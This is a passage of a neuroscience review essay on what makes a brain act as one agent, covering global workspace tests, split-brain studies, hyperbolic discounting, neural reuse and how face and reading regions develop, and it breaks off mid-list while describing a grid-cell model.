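However, the basal ganglia may not be the switch that selects actions. Robert Turner and Michel Desmurget (2010) reviewed experiments in which researchers blocked the main output of the basal ganglia in monkeys. The monkeys made slower, smaller movements, but they could still pick the right movement and perform sequences they had learned. Turner and Desmurget concluded that the basal ganglia mainly help to set how vigorously an animal moves and to teach other regions. If so, the choice may happen largely in the cortex.

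### Broadcasting information to the whole brain

The parts of a brain can hardly work together on something that only one of them has information about. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, addresses this problem. On this theory, most processing takes place in specialized systems that work in parallel outside awareness. A little information at a time enters a network of widely connected cells, found especially in the prefrontal cortex, and the network makes it available to all the other systems. The theory is mainly about consciousness, which it identifies with this broadcast. But the broadcast would also help a person act as one agent, since the systems for speech, movement and memory could all respond to the same smell of burning.

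Dehaene and colleagues (2001) showed people words for about 30 milliseconds each. When patterns appeared just before and after a word, people could not see it, and the word produced weak brain activity, mostly in areas that process written words. When blank screens replaced the patterns, people saw the word, and activity spread to parietal and frontal regions.

The hardest test of workspace theory so far came from the Cogitate consortium, which brought together its defenders, defenders of a rival called integrated information theory, and neutral researchers. They agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes that stayed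 on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because what the person was conscious of changed both times.

In patients with electrodes in their brains, more than a hundred prefrontal sites responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal sites showed both this burst and the predicted second one. A looser search found one site with both, but its responses came earlier than predicted. Some sites in visual areas did show both bursts, so the method could detect them. Prefrontal activity also distinguished faces from objects, but the electrodes there picked up no information about which way a face was pointing, although people could plainly see that. The rival theory also failed one of its central predictions.

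The result damages the theory of consciousness more than it damages the idea that broadcasting coordinates behavior. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract information, such as categories. That might be enough for choosing what to do, if other regions supply the details when needed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in non-human primates and mice.

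### Learning from the same teacher

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory that would explain some of the brain's unity by how its parts learn. As Asterisk describes it, the brain has a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and striatum and starts out knowing very little. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution, and trains the learning subsystem with reward signals. Because the same signals train different regions, those regions can come to serve the same ends without moment-to-moment direction.

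A person feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a respected colleague, even though the fixed circuits have no concept of a respected colleague. Byrnes explains this with what he calls *Thought Assessors*, circuits in the learning subsystem that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. For example, fixed circuits might make a baby laugh when the baby detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of cortical activity come before laughter. As the child's concepts grow, this Thought Assessor can respond to a joke as well as to a tickle. Another Thought Assessor predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

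Two findings fit the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would place an elaborate innate teacher. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and sleep, which might explain why they have so many cell types. When a young songbird practices, some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the song it has memorized, so the brain can generate rewards from its own comparisons. A bird could make such comparisons, though, without having Thought Assessors in Byrnes's sense. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but says its details are far from validated.

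The theory also doesn't fully explain how the brain acts as one agent. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of different teaching signals, which could train parts of the brain to favor conflicting actions. Acting as one agent would then depend on something that weighs them against one another, such as the overall estimate of reward.

### Clever patients who could not run errands

Brain damage can leave a person's separate abilities intact and still disrupt the order in which the person uses them. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe damage from head injuries. All three did well on standard intelligence tests but had great trouble organizing their daily lives.

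Shallice and Burgess sent the patients to a shopping street to run errands. They had to buy some small items, find out a few facts, such as the price of a pound of tomatoes, and be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop without buying something. The tasks were easy and the patients understood the instructions, but they worked inefficiently and broke more rules than healthy people did. In an office version, they had 15 minutes for six simple jobs and knew they should try all of them, but they spent too long on some and never reached others.

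Shallice and Burgess suggested that people who plan to do something later set up a mental marker, so that a later event, such as passing the baker's, interrupts what they are doing. Without the marker, they remember the plan but don't act on it at the right time. This resembles goal neglect, but it happens over minutes and among ordinary distractions. Three patients with widespread injuries are not enough to identify exactly which tissue matters. But their cases suggest that solving a problem and getting through a morning of problems in a sensible order are partly different abilities, and that acting as one agent over time requires the second.

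### Split brains

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that forms the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. These split-brain patients seemed remarkably normal afterwards, and the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry wanted to know why. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he began with cats and monkeys, and also cut some of their visual fibers so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. He concluded that each hemisphere had "its own independent perceptual, learning, memory, and other mental processes", as quoted in The Scientist's *Split Brain Syndrome*.

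In the 1960s Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested human patients. Whatever appears to the left of where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Patients who saw an object on the left would say they had seen nothing, then pick out the correct object with their left hand. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a later test in which researchers showed the word "hot" to one hemisphere of a patient called J.W. and "dog" to the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never drew a hot dog. Many textbooks concluded that the operation creates two minds.

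Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Split brain* (2017). They confirmed that two patients could not compare what they saw on the left with what they saw on the right. But the patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and where it was, about equally well with either hand or in words. Oxford University Press (2017) summed up the team's proposal as one agent who controls the whole body but has two visual streams that never come together.

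Volz and colleagues, who included Gazzaniga, replied that two separate streams of consciousness can look like one if the hemispheres pass each other hints. A patient called L.B. could name numbers from 2 to 9 when they appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". One hemisphere might also signal a location to the other with a slight eye movement. Each hemisphere may also have some control of the hand on its own side, or connections below the cortex may carry rough information across. Volz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was split between the left and right sides. The split didn't help people with intact brains, so the patients seem to have been running two searches at once.

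The disagreement continues. In *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023), a patient could not match shapes across the midline, despite being confident, but could combine the two halves in slow, deliberate steps. The most recent evidence favors the classical picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues touched the fingers of patients whose hands were hidden from their view. Three patients with a fully cut callosum indicated the right spot on 36 of 38 trials when they answered with the hand that had been touched, but on only 7 of 41 when they had to show the matching spot on the other hand. One of them insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand well.

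A fourth patient, whose surgeon had spared about a centimeter at the back of the callosum, got 10 out of 10 both ways and showed no sign of disconnection in vision, language or building patterns with blocks. He was tested about six years after the operation, so his brain had time to reorganize. UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Michael Miller Explores The Boundaries Of Split-Brain Consciousness* (2025) reports a companion study in which activity in the two hemispheres stayed largely synchronized in patients with even a little of the callosum left. These studies involve very few people and often few trials, but they suggest that a narrow connection can be enough to coordinate the hemispheres.

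Perception is therefore more clearly divided in these patients than action is. In *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), researchers from both camps agreed that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two. They also considered the possibility that the number of agents isn't a whole number, or that two agents share some of their experiences and decisions. Still, these patients usually feel unchanged and behave normally around other people. Their hemispheres share a body and habits formed before surgery, which in daily life seems to make up for much of the lost connection between them.

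### How consistent are human goals?

If injury can make a mind less unified, an uninjured mind might be less unified than it seems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple agents that have no minds of their own. In a child playing with blocks, one agent builds a tower and another acts to knock it down. The longer they conflict, the weaker the play agent becomes against its own rivals, such as hunger.

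Kaj Sotala's *Modularity and Buzzy* summarizes a book by Robert Kurzban, who thinks that nothing commands the brain's modules or makes their contents agree. In one of his examples, people choosing between four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then explained the choice by the color or texture. He compares them with split-brain patients, whose speech also comes from systems with no access to the real cause of their behavior. Fodor held the opposite view, that if a community of computers lived in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge". One reader of Sotala's summary objected that contradictory beliefs don't require modules, since a single database can store two contradictory statements. The stockings example shows that people don't always know why they chose something, but they could still have consistent goals.

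Changes of mind are better evidence of conflicting goals. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's present value is its amount divided by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. Suppose a very impatient person, with *k* = 0.2, can have either $50 on a certain day or $80 five days later.

| Days until the $50 | Present value of the $50 | Present value of the $80 | Preferred |
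|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10.00 | $13.33 | $80 |
| 4 | $27.78 | $28.57 | $80 |
| 3 | $31.25 | $30.77 | $50 |
| 0 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $50 |

The person plans to wait for the $80 but gives in as the $50 gets close, although neither reward has changed. If value fell by the same percentage every day, the person would never switch. At 10 percent a day, the $80 is worth about $47 when the $50 is available, so the person would take the $50. They would also have preferred it 20 days earlier, because both values would have been smaller in the same proportion. Ainslie concluded that a person is a series of temporary interests that bargain with and try to outwit one another.

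Not everyone switches. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995) found that nearly all their participants switched, but when Yoram Halevy (2015) asked people to choose again weeks later, at least half made the same choice as before. A defender of the single-agent view can also argue that someone who gives in has made a mistake or learned something new about the temptation.

Brain scans seemed at first to show two sub-agents. Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) scanned people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. Parts of the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex were more active when an option was immediate, while lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active in all the choices. The latter regions were relatively more active when people chose the later option. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one compete.

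Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) proposed a simpler explanation. People value immediate rewards more, so a region that tracks value will respond more strongly to them even if it processes all rewards the same way. They had each participant choose between $20 now and a larger amount later, and used the choices to work out how much that person valued each delayed amount. Activity in the regions thought to favor immediate rewards followed these values, including those of rewards months away. In 2010 they reported that activity there did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available.

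The one-system account of valuation is stronger, but valuing something is only part of choosing it. When Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, people chose immediate rewards more often but rated the rewards the same. So one region can help a person act on a preference that other regions compute. Ainslie's theory holds up better than McClure's in this dispute because the competing interests it describes are one person's preferences at different times, which the same cells could compute.

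### What keeps a person's choices consistent

Ainslie also offered an explanation of how impatient people stick to plans. Suppose a person chooses between $50 now and $80 later every ten days, and sees today's choice as setting a precedent for the next four. The five payments of $50 have a total present value of about $89 and the five payments of $80 about $91, so the person waits. If the precedent covered only the next three choices, the $50 payments would still be worth about 48 cents more. Seeing choices as precedents helps only while the person expects to keep waiting, because someone who is sure of giving in next time has little reason to hold out today.

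People act as one agent to varying degrees, and what keeps them unified depends on the length of time. For a second or two, having one body is mostly enough, since nobody can walk in two directions at once. Over an afternoon, people also need systems that keep a goal active and bring back postponed plans. Shallice and Burgess's patients seemed to lack these systems. Over years, people rely on rules like those Ainslie describes, and on external arrangements such as pension contributions and promises to people who will remember them.

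None of this points to a special part of the brain for agency that designers of an AI system could leave out. The best-supported mechanisms compare options and keep plans going, and a collection of AI services would need something similar to complete a long project. But the parts of a person also share a body, a memory and a reputation, which separate services need not share.

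## Does each brain region have only one job?

The specialized parts of a brain may share tissue as well as a body and a memory. Neurologists have linked Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, with speech since the 1860s. But it also becomes active when people prepare a movement, imitate someone else's action or listen to music. Anderson (2010) argues in *Neural reuse* that such cases are the rule, and that circuits the brain acquired for one purpose commonly take on others, often without losing the first. If so, removing a part to get rid of one ability might damage several.

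### The same parts in different combinations

Anderson distinguishes a circuit's *working*, the low-level operation it performs, from its *uses*, the abilities that depend on this operation. The working stays roughly the same as the circuit gains new uses. In one of his examples, people had trouble both with arithmetic and with telling their own fingers apart when researchers electrically stimulated a site in the left parietal lobe. Anderson and a colleague suggest that a circuit for keeping track of fingers may work like a row of storage slots, which would be just as useful for numbers.

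On this view, two abilities can depend on many of the same regions and differ mainly in how those regions work together, much as "stop" and "post" use the same four letters. Anderson's reason for expecting this is that evolution may often find it easier to reuse an existing circuit than to build a new one. He derives three predictions:

1. A typical region should serve many kinds of task.
2. Older regions should serve more kinds of task than newer ones, because they have been available for longer.
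3. Abilities that evolved recently should use more regions, and more widely scattered ones. More useful circuits already existed by the time these abilities appeared, and there was no reason for those circuits to be neighbors.

If evolution had instead built new circuits for each ability, we would expect each ability's circuits to lie close together, since long connections use more energy.

To test the first prediction, Anderson pooled 1,469 fMRI experiments from 11 domains, including vision, language, mathematics, emotion and the control of movement. Each experiment compared a task with a control, so the brain activity from merely seeing the words in a language task would mostly cancel out. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, the average region was active in about nine of the 11 domains. He then divided it into 998 small regions. Of the 968 that were active at all, 92 percent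 were active in at least two domains, and the average was 4.3 domains.

The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Researchers disagree about which parts of the cortex are older, so Anderson assumed that the back is older than the front, which he admits is an oversimplification. Regions further back were active in more domains, but position explained only about 10 percent of the variation. The result is still surprising, because the visual areas at the back are supposed to be among the most specialized in the brain.

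To test the third prediction, he compared how widely brain activity was spread in each of eight domains. Activity was most scattered for language, followed by reasoning and memory, and least scattered for attention. This fits the prediction, since language evolved recently. But a widely scattered network can still serve only one ability, as the language network seems to.

Anderson also looked at which regions tended to be active together. Different domains used overlapping sets of regions, but each had its own pattern of co-activation. This result most directly supports his view, since it suggests that the connections between active regions are a better guide to what a person is doing than a list of those regions.

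Anderson added a domain to a region's total if the region was active in even one experiment in that domain. A region that responds strongly to faces and weakly to cars gets the same score as one that responds equally to both. So a region could be active in several of his domains and still be specialized.

### How reading found a place in the brain

Reading is a clear example of a new ability using cortex that evolved for other purposes. Writing is about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until recently, so evolution has not had time to produce circuits for reading. Yet people who can read have a region that responds more to written words than to other things they see. This region, the *visual word form area*, lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, close to areas that respond to faces, and is in about the same place whatever writing system a person uses.

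In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, Dehaene and Cohen (2007) explain this with their neuronal recycling hypothesis. They propose that a cultural skill requires a "neuronal niche", a set of circuits that already do most of what the skill needs, which learning then adapts. Reading needs cortex that can recognize small shapes wherever they appear. It also requires people to distinguish very similar words, such as "hair" and "lair", which may be why the brain processes words and faces in nearby areas.

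If the niche limits what people can learn, writing systems should have features in common, and they do. Letters in different scripts average about three strokes, and junctions shaped like a T or a Y occur with similar frequency across scripts. But scripts might share these features because they make letters easier to write by hand, so this evidence is only suggestive. The hypothesis also implies that the further a new skill is from what the cortex already does, the harder it should be to learn, and the more learning it should disrupt the older function.

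Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, looked for such effects in 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had learned to read as adults without going to school as children, and 31 had gone to school. People who never learned to read usually never went to school either, so the researchers needed the second group to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

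The participants looked at letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards in the scanner while watching for a star. The better they could read, the more strongly the word area responded to letters. People who had learned to read as adults showed this response too. A group average could hide an equally strong response in people who couldn't read if its location varied from brain to brain, so the researchers also measured the response at each person's most word-responsive point. It still rose with reading skill, which explained nearly half of the variation between people.

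Learning to read also seemed to reduce the amount of cortex that responds to faces. At the site of the word area, people who could not read responded more to faces than schooled readers from a similar social background did. But this effect was small, and across all 63 people it fell short of statistical significance. The response at the center of each person's face-selective cortex did not change with reading skill, but the response several millimeters away was weaker in better readers, as though the response to words had kept the response to faces from spreading there. People who had learned to read as adults showed little sign of this competition, perhaps because the visual cortex is more malleable in childhood. The researchers did not test whether good readers are worse at recognizing faces.

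Learning to read changed more than the word area. In people who could read, written sentences activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network that responds to speech. The word area gives writing access to the language system a person already has, so learning to read does not require a second one. This part of the result fits Anderson's idea that new abilities come largely from new connections between old parts.

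### Following children as they learn

Comparing adults cannot show what a patch of cortex did before its owner learned to read, so Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. Responses to words appeared at the usual site within months, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely stable. The tissue that became the word area was close to, but distinct from, the tissue that responded to faces. It had previously responded weakly to tools, and it kept that preference while adding a stronger response to words.

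In these children, the response to words developed in cortex with no strong specialization, without displacing the existing response to faces. It may later have limited how far the response to faces could grow. That would agree with the adult study, in which the center of the face response was unaffected. Ten children are a small sample, though, and a year may be too short to see slow effects.

Some researchers also think that reading helps push face recognition towards the right hemisphere. Word recognition tends to settle in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are, and *The Trajectory of Hemispheric Lateralization in the Core System of Face Processing* describes the proposal that words and faces compete there during childhood. *Hemispheric dominance in reading system alters contribution to face processing lateralization* reports that face regions lean right and reading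 regions lean left in both children and adults. The proposal predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that one shift caused the other.

### Recycling is only one kind of reuse

Recycling happens within a person's lifetime, usually through teaching, and adapts cortex for a cultural skill related to what that cortex already does. Reuse in general also includes changes over millions of years of evolution. In Anderson's version, a circuit can come to support a very different ability by gaining new connections, with little change inside the circuit. Anderson usually assumes that a patch of cortex performs one fixed operation, whereas Dehaene and Cohen need to assume only that it suits some tasks better than others.

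Even excellent evidence about reading would not establish that reuse is a general principle of brain organization. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), one of the commentaries by other researchers published with *Neural reuse*, expresses doubt that such a principle exists. Languages also reuse a few speech sounds to build thousands of words, and the commentary attributes this to particular facts about how people produce, hear and learn speech. It suggests that cases of neural reuse may likewise have separate causes, despite resembling one another.

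Anderson concedes that neither his theory nor Dehaene and Cohen's explains how one circuit can handle different kinds of information. A programmer can reuse software by copying it for each task, but the brain has to use the same physical circuit every time.

### Can averaging create the overlap?

Researchers who believe in specialized regions have a strong reply to evidence of reuse. The overlap may come from averaging different people's brains, a problem functional localizers are meant to avoid. Suppose the front of a 30-millimeter strip of cortex responds only to language, and the back responds to hard tasks of every kind. If the border is 10 millimeters from the front in Ann's brain and 20 millimeters from the front in Ben's, the middle third of the averaged strip will appear to respond to both, although no point in either brain does.

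Anderson's counts are open to this objection. They draw on published results from different groups of people, and he assigned each activation to the nearest region if it lay within 13 millimeters of the region's center. Two neighboring patches with different jobs could easily be assigned to the same region.

When he moved from 66 regions to 998, the average number of domains per region fell from nine to 4.3, as one would expect if the large regions had combined smaller neighbors with different jobs. The drop doesn't settle the matter, though, because there were only about 11 activations for each small region, and some regions may have served other domains that too few experiments had tested. Examining people one at a time is a better test.

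When Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher examined Broca's area person by person in 2012, the supposed overlap between language and general problem solving disappeared. Patches that responded strongly to sentences but hardly at all to other difficult tasks lay beside patches of the multiple-demand network, which is involved in general problem solving. Broca's area as a whole therefore has many jobs, but the language patches within it seem to be much more specialized. This would also explain why so many unrelated tasks activate Broca's area in studies that average people together.

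The experiment doesn't refute reuse altogether, because the patches next to the language areas do serve many tasks in each person. It also didn't include every activity that Anderson lists, such as imitating actions. And fMRI can't show whether two tasks use the same cells within a patch.

Behavioral experiments avoid the averaging problem, since interference happens inside one person. People often remember a phone number by repeating it silently, which uses regions involved in speaking. They remember less if they have to say something else at the same time. They also confuse items that sound alike, which is hard to explain by distraction alone and suggests that short-term memory uses the mechanisms of speech. Anderson thinks such sharing seldom causes trouble because people rarely face all their problems at once, though it can matter to someone operating complicated machinery.

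### Removing one ability when abilities share parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the imaging evidence that cognitive systems are at best weakly localized, in overlapping networks, which counts against the strong form of Fodor's claim of fixed neural architecture. This is a fair verdict on the cortex as a whole, but the language patches come closer to Fodor's description than the averaged data suggest. Fodor expected specialization and innateness to go together, but the word area is specialized even though nobody is born with cortex set aside for reading.

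Carruthers compares a modular mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the speakers without touching the tape deck. He accepts that modules share parts. Anderson replies that if they share enough parts, the brain is more like a boom box, in which changing a chip to improve the radio may also change how the tape player works. Salatiello argues that sparse connections between modules limit the damage when one fails, but they can't stop damage to a circuit from affecting two abilities that both use it.

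The word area is better evidence for specialization. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes a patient with epilepsy whose surgeons removed cortex that responded to words. The patient developed pure alexia, a loss of normal reading that leaves speech intact, and the brain's response to written words disappeared. In other people this region also responds to faces and tools, yet removing it mainly affected reading. One patient can't show how often surgery would be so selective, and Anderson points out that many patients famous for a single deficit turn out to have others. Simulations also show that damage at one place can cause a specific deficit in a network with no modules, so a selective loss doesn't prove that a dedicated circuit exists.

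How much removing one ability harms others therefore depends on whether it needs a part that the others can do without. Reading seems to have such a part, whereas arithmetic may share one with awareness of the fingers. But even surgery that stops a person from reading doesn't erase what they have learned from books.

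## How does cortical specialization develop?

Reading is so recent that the word area must owe its specialization to learning. The origin of the face area is harder to determine. Primates have needed to recognize one another for millions of years, and the face area appears in much the same place in nearly every adult, as it would if genes determined its location. But nearly every adult has also been looking at faces since birth, so adult brains alone can't show whether the area comes from genes or experience.

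### Innate content, competition or a biased start

According to the innate account, genes assign a patch of cortex to a particular kind of content, such as faces, perhaps by giving it a rough template of two eyes above a mouth. Experience may trigger and sharpen the patch, but it does not determine its function. Fodor held a similar view of his modules.

The British psychologist Mark Johnson proposed *interactive specialization* instead. In a young brain, he argued, many regions respond a little to many kinds of input. Small initial differences make one region slightly better than its neighbors at handling a certain kind, so it handles more of that input, improves, and gradually stops responding to most others. Connected regions also influence each other as they develop, so a region's function depends partly on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. Annette Karmiloff-Smith,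 a developmental psychologist, made a similar argument about the mind as a whole, calling the process *modularization*. In her account, children start with mild biases towards some kinds of input, and modules take years to form. If she was right, a patient who loses only face recognition shows that adults have a specialized part for it, but not that babies do.

Newborn cortex may also have a layout that isn't specific to any subject, such as a map of positions in the visual field or a set of long-distance connections, and learning may turn this layout into specialized regions. This fits easily with Johnson's theory, which requires some initial difference for competition to magnify. A strong enough layout would largely determine, before competition begins, where each region forms.

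### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

The most direct test of the innate account is to study an animal that has never seen a face. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) wore welders' masks while hand-raising three macaques. A curtain hid other monkeys from view, but the three could still hear and smell them. Because isolation can damage development in general, the researchers played with the macaques several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered dummies to cling to. They then scanned these three monkeys, and four others that had grown up seeing faces, as they looked at pictures.

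By the age of 200 days, the four normally raised monkeys had several patches that responded more to faces than to objects. The patches lay along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, and stayed in the same places from scan to scan. In the deprived monkeys, responses to faces were weak or absent, and the location of any responses changed between scans. After the researchers excluded tissue that preferred objects, maps of face responses from different sessions had an average correlation of 0.72 in the normal monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones.

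The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual system looked normal. They had the usual map of the visual field, and their patches for bodies and scenes were in the usual places. Their patches for hands, which they had seen every day, were if anything larger than those of control monkeys, averaging 311 cubic millimeters against 202. So the deprivation had a specific effect and left the visual cortex able to specialize in other things.

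Arcaro and colleagues explain the result without a face template. A newborn macaque's visual system already contains a map in which some cortex represents the center of gaze and some the edges of the visual field. The normal monkeys tended to look straight at faces even before they had face patches, so faces kept activating the cortex that represents the center of gaze. Scenes fill the whole visual field, and scene patches form in the cortex that represents its edges. Regions can therefore form in predictable places because animals have consistent ways of looking at the world. In *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019) suggest that the same rules shape face processing and the cortex in general.

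The face-deprivation experiment used only three monkeys, and it can't fully distinguish patches that never formed from patches that formed and then disappeared. In normal infant monkeys, the patches are absent at birth and emerge over the first five or six months. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed this process in four monkeys, scanning two of them from the age of ten days to more than two years. This late emergence makes it less likely that the deprived monkeys formed patches and then lost them, though a genetic program could also start late and need exposure to faces to continue. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys saw faces, so the experience may have to come within a certain period.

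Researchers also disagree about why infants look at faces. The deprived monkeys showed no preference for them, which suggests that the habit is learned. But *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred both monkey and human faces. After they had seen only monkey faces or only human faces, they preferred the kind they had seen. Johnson's theory is compatible with both findings, because it attributes a baby's first glances at faces to structures below the cortex, with the cortex taking over later. Livingstone, who took part in the deprivation experiment, supports that model but rejects the idea of a face template. Even an innate interest in faces would not imply an innate face area, since the interest might only give the cortex faces to learn from.

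Sight may not be the only source of that learning. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports face-selective responses near the usual site in people blind from birth who explored 3D-printed faces by touch.

### Face, scene and body regions in babies

If specialization takes a lot of experience, young babies should show little specialization. This is difficult to check because a baby has to lie still in a scanner while awake. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reports that only 9 of 17 babies, aged three to eight months, kept still enough to give usable data. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more to faces than to scenes, or more to scenes than to faces, arranged much as in adults. But a region that responds more to faces than to scenes might respond as much to bodies or toys as it does to faces.

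Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, made a stricter comparison, using a scanner coil they built for infants' heads to test babies of two to nine months with images of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. They found one region selective for faces, one for scenes and one for bodies, all at the usual adult sites. They also report that early maps of simpler visual properties do not explain these responses, which counts against the regions merely reacting to the shapes or positions that faces tend to have. In four other regions that are selective in adults, the babies' responses did not reach statistical significance. These regions may develop later, or there may have been too little data to detect the effect.

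In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined two sets of scans, covering 65 babies, the youngest 2.6 months old, and found face-selective responses in several parts of the cortex. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* found scene regions in babies two to nine months old, before they can find their own way around, so these regions don't seem to need much independent movement to develop.

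Electrical recordings suggest slower development. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* describes recordings from electrodes on babies' heads as they watched a rapid stream of pictures in which one category, such as faces, recurred 0.857 times a second. If a baby's brain distinguishes faces from the other pictures, its activity should have a rhythm at that rate. This rhythm was missing in the 17 babies aged three to four months and appeared over visual areas only in older babies. Scalp electrodes may miss weak activity on the underside of the brain, though, and a quick series of still pictures may engage a baby less than the movies used in the scanner. Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022), in *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, found that babies' responses build up more slowly than adults' after a picture appears and depend on simpler visual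 features.

These results show that face regions don't need years of practice to develop. They may still need experience, because even a two-month-old has spent much of its waking life looking at faces. The results are somewhat hard to reconcile with the findings of Arcaro and colleagues, whose monkeys took about half a year to develop face patches even though monkeys generally mature faster than humans. Human infants may start with a stronger bias than the one found in the monkey experiments.

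### Connections that are there before reading

Researchers can observe the cortex before a child learns to read. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at about five, when they could read at most a few short words, and again at eight, when they could read. The researchers located each child's word area in the later scans and looked at the same tissue in the earlier ones.

In 14 five-year-olds who could not yet read, the future word area did not respond more to letters than to faces or invented letters, although the left face area already responded more to faces. In eight other five-year-olds who could read, the word area did respond more to letters, so the scanner could have detected this preference in the non-readers if it had been there.

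The connections did differ, however. For 11 of the non-readers, the researchers had also used diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water in the brain to estimate where bundles of nerve fibers run. They tried to predict from these early connections where the word area would form:

1. For each point in a large strip of visual cortex, they measured how strongly it was connected to the rest of the brain at age five.
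2. They used ten of the children to train a model linking a point's connections at five to its response to words at eight.
3. They applied the model to the eleventh child, using only that child's scan from age five.
4. They repeated this with a different child left out each time, and compared the predictions with the children's actual responses.

These predictions scored 0.47 on a standard measure of correlation (Fisher's *z*). Predictions based on the average of the other children's word responses at eight scored only 0.26, so a child's own wiring before learning to read was a better guide than other readers' word responses. The predicted word area was about 1.3 millimeters from the real one on average. At five, the future word area already had stronger connections than the nearby face area did to parts of the left temporal lobe that probably handle language.

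This is good evidence that the brain's wiring influences where the region forms, but 11 children are a small group, and a prediction doesn't prove that the connections cause the specialization. The non-readers had also been looking at letters for years. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, avoided that problem by using scans taken within a week of birth. Activity at the site where adults have a word area was already more correlated with activity in language regions than activity in neighboring visual cortex was.

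The connections continue to develop afterwards. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* found that the word area's link with Broca's area emerged at about age six and strengthened until twenty, the oldest age examined. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* also found differences in connectivity between children who were beginning to read and those who were not.

Saygin and colleagues argue that the word area doesn't take over cortex that already prefers faces or shapes. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues found that the site had a weak preference for tools before children learned to read. These results are compatible because the five-year-olds in Saygin's study saw no tools in the scanner. In both cases, the site is not initially specialized for reading. It is suitable because it receives the right kind of visual signal and can pass it on to regions that handle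 language.

### How gradual differences can produce sharp borders

A layout that varies gradually from one place to the next would seem to predict regions that blend into one another. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, show how it can produce distinct modules instead. They modeled grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. As an animal explores, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern. The spacing of the pattern is the same for all the cells in a module but jumps from one module to the next, even though the properties of the cells seem to change gradually along that part of the brain. The model works like this:

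1. Start with a sheet of cells in which each cell mostly suppresses its neighbors. Uniform activity is unstable, so the sheet settles into a regular pattern of active spots. The wider the suppression, the further apart the spots are.
2. Make the suppression gradually wider from one end of the sheet to the other. The spacing then grows gradually as well, and there are no modules.
3. Add a second interaction that has the same width everywhere and reaches a little further than the first. If, for example, it excites cells at a distance *d*, it strengthens patterns in which another spot lies exactly that far away. It therefore favors spacings of *d*, *d*/2, *d*/3 and so on.
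4. In each place, the first interaction favors a broad range of spacings. The cells settle on whichever spacing in the series fits that range best.
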